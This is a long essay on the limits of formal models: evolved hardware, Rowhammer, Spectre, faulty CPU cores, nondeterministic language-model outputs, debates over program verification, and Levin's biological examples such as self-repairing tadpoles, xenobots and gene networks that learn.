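When people evolve a device on real hardware, the search can exploit physical effects that no simulation contains. Digital chips allow this because their gates are amplifiers. A gate amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that give every gate time to settle, including using a clock or something similar to hold back signals that loop round to where they started. As long as they follow these rules, they can treat the chip as a system of 0s and 1s.

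In a 1996 experiment described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm ignore these rules. He used a chip with a grid of cells, where software settings determine each cell's logical function and its connections to its neighbours. A corner of 10 by 10 cells had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The corner had no clock. The tones' periods are about a hundred thousand times longer than the few nanoseconds its cells take to react, and many people told Thompson the task couldn't be done.

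The corner's settings form a string of 1,800 bits. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, and measured how much the average output differed between the two tones. It then bred the next generation from the better strings. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone, and after 220 generations the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared.

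Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He removed from the circuit diagram every cell with no path of wires to the output, which left about half. Separately, he fixed cells at constant values on the chip itself and looked for the largest set he could fix without harming performance. The circuit worked less well when he fixed some of the cells he had removed from the diagram, even though no path of wires connected them to the output. Thompson thought they probably influenced their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wiring.

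In later tests, the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type, and warming or cooling it shifted the frequencies it could tell apart. Its output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and settles within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But most of the gates settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and researchers looked for activity during the rest of the pulse and found none.

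A long pulse and a short one leave every gate in Thompson's circuit in the same logical state, but the circuit then behaves differently. Something else in the silicon must retain how long the pulse lasted, so a logic diagram of the circuit isn't complete about steps. In the same way, someone who could see only the list in bubble sort couldn't tell what would happen next, because the list doesn't show the position of the next comparison. Researchers simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray electrical effects, and also built it from separate chips, but neither version worked.

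The chip's manufacturer could fairly reply that the logical model was meant only for circuits that follow the design rules. Thompson's result therefore shows that the model depends on those rules being followed, not that it is wrong about ordinary designs. The algorithm was rewarded only for results, so nothing in its reward favored circuits that followed the rules.

### Memory errors and timing

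Programs that follow the rules for programmers can still run into effects that those rules leave out. Main memory stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory rewrites every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. Cells sit in rows, and reading a cell requires switching the voltage on a wire that runs along its row. Each switch slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, making their cells lose charge a little faster. If a program uses the same row often enough between two rewrites, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip.

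In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues published a study of this effect, now known as Rowhammer. They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them. In the most sensitive module, about 139,000 accesses were enough to cause an error. An ordinary computer can easily make that many in the 64 milliseconds between rewrites, which works out to one access every 460 nanoseconds.

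Programmers rely on a model in which a memory address keeps its value until an instruction writes a new one, but Rowhammer can change the value without such a write. Suppose bubble sort is sorting 3, 1, 2 and the last binary digit of the 3 flips, so that 11 becomes 10. The program will return 1, 2, 2, which is in ascending order but no longer contains the original numbers. The algorithm is still correct, and so is a proof that it sorts, because such a proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its model describes.

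Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in January 2018, exploits the timing of a processor whose results are all correct. A processor often reaches a point where the next instruction depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet. To save time, it guesses which instruction comes next, carries on, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. Discarding the work restores the registers and memory but not the cache, a small, fast store of copies of recently used data. The processor can fetch data from the cache in a few nanoseconds, while main memory may take around a hundred, so the discarded work can affect how long later operations take. If that work involved secret data, another program may be able to infer part of the secret from the timing.

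A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. On a processor with this weakness, every instruction does what the manual specifies, so checking all the values in registers and memory would reveal no error, even though the secret had leaked. In Floridi's terms, time wasn't among the observables. This failing differs from the one behind Rowhammer, where the programmer's model makes a false prediction.

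### Processor cores that miscalculate

A single chip can depart from a model that accurately describes others of the same design. In 2021 engineers at Facebook, now Meta, described a processor that made files disappear during decompression. They traced the fault to one of the chip's cores, or processing units. When a program on that core raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the fraction, the answer was 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for the power of 52. The core reported no error, so the software took the size of a file to be zero and didn't write it. The company found hundreds of faulty processors in its fleet.

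Google engineers reported the same year that they were finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core consistently made the same mistake when encrypting messages. When it decrypted a message it had encrypted, the mistake cancelled out and the original message came back, so a test on that core alone would have found nothing wrong. On any other machine, the encrypted message decrypted to nonsense.

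Such faults come from small defects in manufacture or from ageing. They may affect only certain instructions, or appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds. Checking the design doesn't reveal them, because the design is sound. Engineers have to test each core, and retest it as it ages.

The engineers blamed the faulty core and took it out of service. It would have been odd to revise the processor's manual or the rules of arithmetic instead. A formal model of a processor is partly a description and partly a standard, so people reject a device that does not match it. A biologist whose model of a cell does not match the cell, by contrast, has to change the model. Still, the faulty cores show that nobody can learn everything about a particular chip from the model of its type.

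### Sums that depend on their order

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, though it makes no difference in ordinary arithmetic. This happens because a processor stores fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Suppose it kept only three digits. Then 1.00 + 0.004 would round to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 would again change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 would round to 1.01. Processors keep about sixteen digits in the most common format, but the same effect occurs. Most programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

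Such differences are visible in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using very long sums to calculate a score for every possible next token. Users can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score. The same question should then get the same answer every time, but often it doesn't.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

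They traced the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The scores then differ in their last digits. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and because each token affects all the later ones, the answers diverge. He's group rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In one of their speed tests, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers of widely used serving software have since added similar modes.

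In 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found that changing the batch size or the number or type of processors could shift one reasoning model's accuracy on a test by up to nine percentage points, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token.

No processor malfunctioned in these experiments. The graphics processors that usually run such models don't always follow the official rounding standard, but their arithmetic is deterministic, so the same sums in the same order would have given the same scores. The answers looked random to the user because they depended on other people's requests, which the user couldn't see. The incomplete model here is the everyday one, in which the question and settings alone determine the answer.

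### Do all abstractions leak?

In 2002 the software developer Joel Spolsky proposed the law of leaky abstractions: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." He meant that details an abstraction should hide can still affect the people who rely on it. One of his examples is TCP, a protocol that resends lost data so that programs can treat the internet as a reliable connection. If somebody cuts the cable, resending cannot help. Another is a large grid of numbers, which a program may read much faster row by row than column by column because of how the memory is organised, although the two should be equivalent.

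The examples are good, but they can't establish a claim about all abstractions. The wording also makes the law hard to refute. If an abstraction seems not to leak, a defender can call it trivial or say that it leaks "to some degree" but nobody has noticed.

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, argues that abstractions should always leak because the properties people rely on don't exist at the lower level. For example, "permission" doesn't exist at the level of bits, so somebody who rearranges the bits can bypass a password without having permission. The essay concludes that such back doors must exist unless someone carefully engineers them away, which means that leaks aren't inevitable. The reason also doesn't apply in general. The number of inversions doesn't appear in any single instruction of bubble sort, yet every swap reduces it by exactly one.

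One formal model can be a perfect abstraction of another. Grouping the cells of cellular automaton rule 146 in threes produces blocks that follow rule 128 exactly, from any starting row and for any length of time. This abstraction is not trivial, because the blocks omit most of what the cells do. The omitted detail never makes the blocks deviate from rule 128.

The law is much more plausible for physical devices, depending on what counts as a leak. Every abstraction leaks by definition if a leak is anything the abstraction leaves out. If a leak is instead an omitted detail that makes the abstraction's own predictions false, then the law depends on facts about devices. Those facts give some support to "all", since any device will misbehave if heated or struck hard enough. But engineers can make the degree of leakage very small. Suppose that a circuit gives a wrong answer once in a thousand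 times. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. Voting doesn't help if the copies all fail together, as they may when they share a design flaw.

### One model at a time

A defender of formal models can reply that each of these leaks has a formal description at another level. A model that counts how often a program has opened each row since the last rewrite can be used to predict which rows are at risk from Rowhammer. In 2020 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues published Spectector, a method that adds the processor's wrong guesses to the model of a program and checks whether they reveal anything that ordinary running would not. Rounding on ordinary processors needed no new model, because an official standard has given exact rules for it since 1985. On this view, a leak refutes only a model at one level, not formal modelling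 as a whole.

The reply is largely right but slightly overstated. A model of Rowhammer has the right form, but engineers still have to measure each module to learn how many accesses its weakest cells can stand. For a faulty core, it is easy to write a rule that makes 1.1 to the power of 53 equal 0, but only after someone has found the error. The models cover these devices because someone experimented first, which supports Levin's advice to test what a system does.

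Thompson's circuit fits the reply least well. Researchers could explain parts of it as ordinary logic, but none of their models reproduced how it retains the length of a pulse. Most engineers would expect a detailed enough model of the silicon to reproduce this. That expectation is reasonable, and four or five successes elsewhere support it, but they don't prove that every leak has a formal description, just as Spolsky's examples don't prove that every abstraction leaks.

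The circuit doesn't support Levin's strong conclusion either. As with the tadpoles, a sceptic can attribute the chip's behaviour to an undiscovered mechanism. The sceptic has better reason to do so here, because the unconnected cells and the effects of temperature already point to an ordinary physical cause.

If a model leaves something out, one can add another level, and for a given purpose this process usually ends. A programmer who wants a sorted list can stop at the algorithm, while someone who designs memory chips has to model charge and leakage. Gurevich advises putting any detail that affects the run into the state, but his advice gives no way to identify those details in advance. Spectector, for example, at first covered only wrong guesses about which way a program would branch, although processors also guess in other ways.

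A complete model of a physical device would need to cover everything the device does, not just what matters for a particular purpose. Because room temperature affects the timing of the circuits and particles from space occasionally flip bits in memory, the modeller would have to include the surroundings or treat them as inputs that the model doesn't predict. The modeller could also measure the starting state only with limited precision.

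Nobody knows whether physics has a lowest level. Even if it does, the model at that level might not determine each next state. In 1978, engineers at Intel found that random memory errors came from trace amounts of radioactive material in the chips' packaging. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, so the best possible model of such a chip would give only the probability of an error at each moment. A model could treat the decays as external to the system, as Gurevich does with coin flips, but then it would not cover everything that happens inside the chip.

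A lower-level description also can't supply the mapping back to higher levels. Someone with a perfect physical model of Shagrir's first device could predict its output voltage for every pair of inputs, but still wouldn't know from the model whether 5 volts counts as a 0 or a 1.

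## What a specification and a proof guarantee

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program gives the right result for every input, even though engineers can't list everything a chip will do. Such a proof, or verification, is a theorem that every run of a formal model of the program meets a specification, as long as certain assumptions hold. Someone who has the proof knows something about runs that nobody has carried out, so verification ought to remove at least some of the surprises that Levin's argument depends on.

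### Proving that a short program sorts

One example is a program that sorts 100 numbers, which the computer scientist W. D. Maurer discusses in one of the letters published as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* in *Communications of the ACM* in November 1979. The program starts at the first place in the list and compares the number there with its right-hand neighbour. If the two are in order, it moves one place to the right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place to the left, or to the right if it is already at the first place. It stops when it reaches the last place.

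The result is in order because, whenever the program is at place i, the first i numbers are in ascending order. This is trivially true at the first place. If the next two numbers it compares are in order, the ordered stretch grows by one and the program moves to its new end. A swap may spoil the order at place i, but the program then steps back to place i − 1, and the first i − 1 numbers have not moved, so they are still in order. A swap at the first place puts the first two numbers in order. So when the program reaches place 100, the whole list is in order, and the list still holds the same numbers because the program only swaps them.

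Robert Floyd published a general form of this method in 1967. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a memo by the computer scientist John McCarthy, Turing and John von Neumann had each used it much earlier on a small program, but neither proof appeared in print until long after its author's death.

It is harder to prove that the program ever stops, because its place in the list moves back and forth. Maurer describes a colleague, an expert in verification, who got stuck trying to find a whole number that falls in every round and can't go below zero. The distance to the last place doesn't work, since it sometimes grows. The number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order doesn't work either; by that measure, bubble sort seemed to go backwards in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Maurer later realised that the number to use is the count of all pairs in the wrong order,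 which are called inversions.

If U is the number of inversions, the expression 2U − i + 99 works. A step to the right without a swap lowers it by one. A swap lowers 2U by two while i changes by one in either direction, so the expression falls by three or by one. For a list of three numbers, 2 takes the place of 99:

| Round | List afterwards | Place | Inversions | 2U − i + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
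| start | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | stops |

The expression also implies that the program needs at most 2U + 99 rounds for 100 numbers, which is 9,999 if the numbers start in reverse order.

The proof relies on the easily overlooked assumption that if two numbers aren't in ascending order, the left one is larger, so swapping them puts them in order. But the standard format for fractional numbers includes a value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero, and every "less than or equal" comparison with NaN is false. Given the list NaN, NaN, 5, the program never stops, because after six rounds it is back at the first position with the original list. The theorem is still true, because it applies to numbers and two of these items aren't numbers.

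A similar oversight affected a widely used program, the search routine that Joshua Bloch wrote for the Java programming language. In 2006 he reported that it had contained a bug for about nine years. The routine found the middle of a stretch of a list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In lists of a billion or more elements, the sum can exceed the largest integer the format allows and come out negative. The method came from a textbook that proved it correct only for integers of unlimited size. Maurer had written in 1979 that a proof that ignores such limits is incomplete without an additional proof about the machine code.

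### Specifications that are too weak

A proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little. If a specification of sorting doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements, a program can meet it by always returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order. Even with that requirement, if the specification only describes what must be true when the program halts, a program that loops for ever meets it. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) describes the extreme case, in which the specification is logically equivalent to "true" and one can prove in a single step that any program meets it.

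Sorting has a short specification, so people notice such gaps. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) give the more complicated example of the French National Railroad's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and another for downhill. They add that an operating system's specification fills volumes and that nobody believes it is complete.

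Maurer accepts this and distinguishes whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved. He expects the bugs in a verified program to be of the kind where it sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't. Richard Hill, in another of the letters, thinks errors in specifications matter more than errors in code. He cites a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 per cent of maintenance time, while improvements for users took 40 per cent.

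### Who reads the proof

De Millo and colleagues mainly argue that program verification is bound to fail, and the French payroll is a side issue. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by hearing the proof from a colleague, rewriting it in their own terms, and using the result elsewhere, rather than by checking a long chain of logical steps. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Verifications are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, so they can't earn trust the way mathematical proofs do.

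They also argue that programs lack continuity. Changing one line can wreck a large system, so there is no reason to expect a proof to survive even a small change, or a big proof to be the sum of small ones. They predict that an automatic verifier, if somebody built one, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

Some readers were delighted, including Allan Pomerantz, a manager who had learned why he needn't look for proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that a program without a demonstration of its correctness is like a conjecture in mathematics. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and whose output people trust even though nobody reads it. He also pointed out that when somebody changes one part of a program, the proofs about the untouched subroutines still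 hold.

De Millo and his co-authors replied that Maurer had enjoyed thinking about an eleven-line sorting program because it was clean and interesting, and they doubted he would give the same attention to a report writer in accounting software. That was a fair point in 1979, when Maurer himself put the cost of verifying a two-page program for writing cheques at about $10,000. In a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport complained that the De Millo paper had offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

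Since then, computers have taken over most of the work of checking proofs, as Coq did for the fifth Busy Beaver value. This largely answers the objection that nobody will read a verification, although people still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and trust the proof checker. It doesn't answer another objection in the same paper, that someone must turn an informal wish into a formal specification and that this step can't itself be formal. A checker also can't find every proof unaided, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding which programs compute what a specification describes.

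### Can a proof say anything about a machine?

In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that programs act on a model of the world. A proof can show that a program meets a specification written in terms of that model, but it cannot show that the model matches the world. Smith gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had allowed for.

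Rapaport once watched a demonstration of a robot that stacked blocks. One block was out of position and the robot dropped it, but the program kept executing "perfectly" as though nothing had happened. The program relied on a model in which every action succeeded. A sensor would have helped, but the program would still have depended on a model of what the sensor's readings meant.

James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification*, arguing that verification can't, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. He reasoned that we can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but that programs running on real machines cause physical events, which no deduction can guarantee.

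Fetzer was arguing against a view held by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, whom Barwise (1989) quotes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Hoare held that one can in principle deduce from a program's text "all the consequences of executing it". This is true if "executing" means running the formal model, since a deterministic model fixes every consequence of a run. But Fetzer is right that it is false of a run on a physical machine, where a disturbed memory cell can change the result.

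Among Fetzer's critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like its logical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. They defended verification as a science that makes very accurate predictions. The logician Barwise thought they had given up too much by treating verification as something other than mathematics. He argued that in all applied mathematics, people prove theorems about models and trust those theorems as far as they have evidence that the model fits. He called treating a model as the thing modelled the Fallacy of Identification, and found that people who verify programs often seem to commit it.

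Every possible behaviour meets Ladkin's trivial specification, so there is a valid proof that any program meets it, including one on real hardware. Ladkin thinks this refutes the claim that verification is impossible. He is right about the literal claim, but the proof can't be used to predict anything about what the machine will do, which was Fetzer's concern.

Paulson (2025), who works on verification, gives a better reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He argues that Fetzer's objection counts only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He also uses a car to explain a weakness of testing. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can guess how the car will manage a steep hill, but a program may be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. De Millo and colleagues used such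 sudden changes in behavior as an argument against verification, but they seem to count more heavily against testing, because a test covers one case and a proof can cover all of them.

### Where verified systems have failed

How much verification helps in practice is an empirical question, and evidence began to accumulate in 2009, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof about seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls memory and decides which program runs when. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof work uncovered roughly 150 more. So the prediction that no real-life program would ever be verified was wrong, although the system was small and the proof took enormous effort.

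Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel behaves only in ways that its abstract specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof also requires that devices able to write directly to memory be either switched off or trustworthy, since they could otherwise change the kernel's data. It doesn't cover how long operations take, so it can't rule out information leaks through timing.

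An assumption can later become a theorem. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that the compiled machine code of one version of seL4 matched its C code. This removed the need to trust the compiler for that version. Other assumptions still need tests. When Paulson asked Klein what his group tests, Klein's answer included code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations it doesn't cover, performance, and whether the verified interface is the one people intended.

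Compilers allow a direct comparison between verified and ordinary code. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) wrote a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiled version gave a different result from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

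One of these was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. The group found errors in its front end, which had no proof at the time. They also found that it could use a memory offset too large for a PowerPC instruction, because the formal model of the processor left out the limit. About six years of processor time turned up no wrong code from the verified middle stages. That doesn't show that those stages have no errors, but the same search found errors in the corresponding stages of all the other compilers.

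Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In eight months of reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. In one system, the network could deliver the same message twice, which the proof assumed wouldn't happen. Three bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools, including one that could make a tool report success without a valid proof. The researchers also looked for errors in the verified protocols for exchanging messages and found none. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the proportions may not carry over to other software.

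In late 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported a failure of the same kind in libcrux, a cryptographic library with many verified parts. The library gave wrong keys and signatures on some Arm machines. Its verified code used small functions that stand for special processor instructions, and the proofs assumed these functions were correct. The programmers had written a substitute for processors that lacked one of these instructions, but it shifted bits by the wrong amount and corrupted a calculation that many other steps relied on. A test between two programs that both used the substitute might well have passed, just as the faulty processor core could decrypt its own messages.

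Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. This fits CompCert's middle stages and the protocols. The three faulty specifications complicate it, because the code met them and a user who relied on the proof would still have got the wrong behaviour.

### Programs that deal with the world

Most of the systems in these studies also differ from a sorting program in that they never produce a final answer. A kernel, for example, keeps responding to requests from other programs, and its designers can't know in advance what those requests will be. In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, Wegner (1996), a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that such systems do things no algorithm can.

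Wegner's reason is that a Turing machine receives all its input before it starts and accepts no more after that. If it can also receive and send messages while it runs, it becomes what he calls an interaction machine. He claims that an interaction machine cannot be reduced to a Turing machine, because an opponent can always extend any finite list of inputs during the run. In one of his examples, a player who knows no chess faces two masters at once and can win half the games by repeating each master's moves on the other's board. In Wegner's view, even a program that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than any Turing machine.

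Wegner concludes that nobody can completely specify a system such as an airline's reservation service. He argues that engineers should instead describe how travel agents, passengers, accountants and others use it, and check its results while it runs.

Critics reply that the theory of computation dealt with this long ago. *Turing's Titanic Machine?*, a review article for the centenary of Turing's birth, discusses an example that Wegner developed with Dina Goldin, the recipe instruction "toss lightly until the mixture is crumbly". The tossing time can't be computed beforehand because it depends on things like humidity. In 1939, however, Turing described a machine that can consult an outside source, which he called an oracle, as it works. Likewise, the cook's procedure is an ordinary program that gets information from the kitchen as it runs. The review also quotes the computer scientist Lance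 Fortnow, who denies that there is any serious debate about the nature of computation.

Gurevich builds his account of interactive algorithms on oracles too, and he thinks interaction is far more common than people notice. Euclid's algorithm, for example, includes a step that takes a remainder but no code for computing it, so the remainder must come from outside the algorithm. He also gives the example of the ruler-and-compass method for drawing a tangent to a circle from a point outside it. At one step, two circles cross at two points, and the method requires choosing either one. In his version, an oracle chooses. The program stores the chosen point, because the oracle might pick a different one if queried again, and checks that it lies on both circles.

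The two sides largely agree about what the machines do. The rule for repeating chess moves between two masters is trivial, and it fully determines each step if the arriving move counts as part of the input. The skill comes from the masters, whom the rule was never meant to describe, so nobody can predict the games from the rule alone. The sorting experiment was similar in that an operating system decided which number acted next. In Gurevich's terms, the order of turns was an oracle's answer.

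Wegner is right that a list of inputs and final outputs is a poor specification for a kernel, but he was too pessimistic about what people could specify instead. seL4's specification covers how the kernel may respond to each request in each state, whatever programs make the requests. The proofs about distributed systems cover every order in which messages may arrive, within stated assumptions about the network. Wegner's practical advice to check results during a run has held up better, since eleven of Fonseca's sixteen bugs occurred where a verified system met its surroundings, and such checks can catch errors there.

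Proofs of this kind also allow for the surprises that interest Levin. Suppose somebody proved that every mixed list without stuck numbers ends in ascending order. We would then know how such a list ends without running it, but the clustering along the way would still be unexpected, and predicting it would take a separate theorem. The proof would also have to assume that every number keeps getting turns, since a number that never acts may stay in the wrong place. The sorting rules can't guarantee this, so anyone relying on the theorem would have to check how the operating system allocates turns.

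## Evidence from cells and organisms

A correctness proof requires a formal model, and biologists have no such model for any animal. When cells do something unexpected, an undiscovered mechanism may be responsible, which is why Levin turned to sorting programs. Biology still matters to his argument because his claim that formal models are incomplete is mainly about living things. Biologists can also measure how much their best models leave out, and some of them argue that no model could account for the rest.

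### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Levin's best-known animal example comes from the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) injected messenger RNA, which cells use as a template for making a protein, into one cell of two-cell embryos. The tadpoles developed abnormal structures on one side of the face. The researchers found that the shape and position of these structures became more normal as the tadpoles aged.

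According to *Bioelectric networks*, a later review, the organs take new paths and cover different distances, as needed, to produce a normal face. This rules out a model in which each organ moves a fixed distance in a fixed direction, since an eye that started a millimetre too far back would finish a millimetre too far back. It doesn't rule out an equally formal model with feedback, in which an organ keeps moving until the signals from its surroundings match some pattern.

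The review also describes newts with abnormally large cells. Their kidney tubules are the usual size but have fewer cells, and when the cells are huge, each one bends around itself to form the tube. A model would fail here if it fixed the number of cells rather than the size of the tube.

The tadpoles' ability has limits. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, exposed embryos to either thioridazine or ivermectin, drugs that deform the face. They measured the tadpoles when feeding began and again when hind-leg buds appeared, well before the change into a frog. After thioridazine, the angle of the mouth and the proportions of the eyes had returned to normal by the second measurement, but parts of the lower jaw still differed from those of untreated tadpoles. After ivermectin,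 the deformities persisted or got worse, and one jaw cartilage had become more abnormal in every tadpole.

Three genes involved in rebuilding tissue were slightly more active in the tadpoles that recovered, and the two groups also differed in their nerves. These differences may not cause the repair, but they are the kind of ordinary mechanism a sceptic would expect. The tadpoles' faces recovered from one drug but not from another, which also doesn't suggest a general ability to reach the right shape. Any model of the repair has to predict both results.

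Flatworms provide a clearer example of an incomplete description. Scientific American reports that in the species *Dugesia japonica*, head cells and tail cells have different voltages. If an experimenter switches the voltages and cuts off the tail, the worm grows a second head there, even though its DNA hasn't changed. The worm's state therefore has to include the voltages, because someone who treated the DNA sequence as the full state would see the same state lead to two different results, as would someone who saw only the list in bubble sort.

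### Xenobots and anthrobots

Biologists often explain a useful behaviour by saying that natural selection favoured it. Levin and his colleagues have made small moving bodies to which this explanation doesn't directly apply. They call the ones made of frog cells xenobots and the ones made of human cells anthrobots.

Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported the first xenobots in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm searched in simulation for arrangements of passive skin cells and contracting heart muscle cells that would travel across a dish, and a microsurgeon then shaped frog tissue to match the best designs. A year later, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues left out the muscle and the shaping. They took frog embryo tissue that would have become skin, and within days it had formed balls covered with cilia, tiny beating hairs that move fluid over a tadpole's skin. The balls swam and could close their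 own wounds.

Also in 2021, Kriegman and colleagues put xenobots of about 3,000 cells each into a dish of loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they swept the loose cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could develop into a new swimming ball. Four of five trials produced one new generation, and the fifth produced two. The researchers then used a simulation to search for a better shape and found one roughly like a ball with a wedge cut out. Real xenobots of this shape produced up to four generations.

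No frog reproduces like this, so selection can't have favoured it as a way of reproducing, but it did favour the traits this depends on, such as beating cilia and cells that stick together. Given these traits and a supply of loose cells, mechanics explains the sweeping. The simulation supports this explanation, because its physical rules included nothing about reproduction and the shape it found still did better in the dish. Levin connects xenobots with his Platonic space, but this result is also a success for an ordinary formal model.

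Gizem Gumuskaya and colleagues described anthrobots in 2023. Each starts as a single cell from the lining of an adult's airway and grows into a ball 30 to 500 micrometres across, with cilia on the outside. Some swim in circles and others in fairly straight lines. The researchers scratched a layer of human neurons in a dish. Where a cluster of anthrobots settled across the gap, the neurons grew back underneath it within about three days. The researchers don't know how the cluster causes this regrowth.

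These experiments are strong evidence against the belief that an organism's genome or evolutionary history reveals everything its cells can do. They can't show that a complete model of the cells would leave something out, because nobody has such a model. The neurons, for instance, may respond to a chemical that airway cells release anyway.

### Gene networks that learn

Models of gene regulatory networks avoid this problem. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes whose products raise or lower one another's activity. A modeller writes a rule or equation for each gene, and a computer calculates how the genes' activity changes over time. If such a model learns, an undiscovered molecule cannot be the cause.

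Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, tested whether brief stimuli could have lasting effects on such models. Among other effects, they looked for the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, which began to salivate at a sound that had repeatedly accompanied food. In a network, the stimulus that stands in for the food changes the activity of a chosen response gene, while a second stimulus, which stands in for the sound, at first does not. If the second stimulus produces the response by itself after the two have occurred together, the network has learned an association. Biswas and colleagues found several kinds of memory, including this one, in models from a wide range of organisms, and they found some memory in random networks too.

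A hypothetical network of two genes shows how a system with fixed rules can learn. Each gene is either on or off. At each step, the memory gene is on if it was on in the previous step, or if food and a sound are both present. The response gene is on if food is present, or if the sound is present and the memory gene was on in the previous step.

| Step | Stimulus | Memory gene | Response gene |
|---|---|---|---|
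| 0 | none | off | off |
| 1 | sound | off | off |
| 2 | food | off | on |
| 3 | food and sound | on | on |
| 4 | none | on | off |
| 5 | sound | on | on |

The network receives the same stimulus in steps 1 and 5 but responds only in step 5. Its rules stay the same, and the difference comes from the memory gene, which switched on in step 3. An observer who saw only the stimuli and the responses might conclude that training had changed the rules.

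In *Conversation #2 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, Levin and his two guests discuss how a model can store a memory when training doesn't change its wiring. In the simplest case, the invented network, the memory is part of the network's state. Once its memory gene switches on, it can never switch off, but larger models are more flexible. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, reports that further stimuli can erase a memory without changing the wiring.

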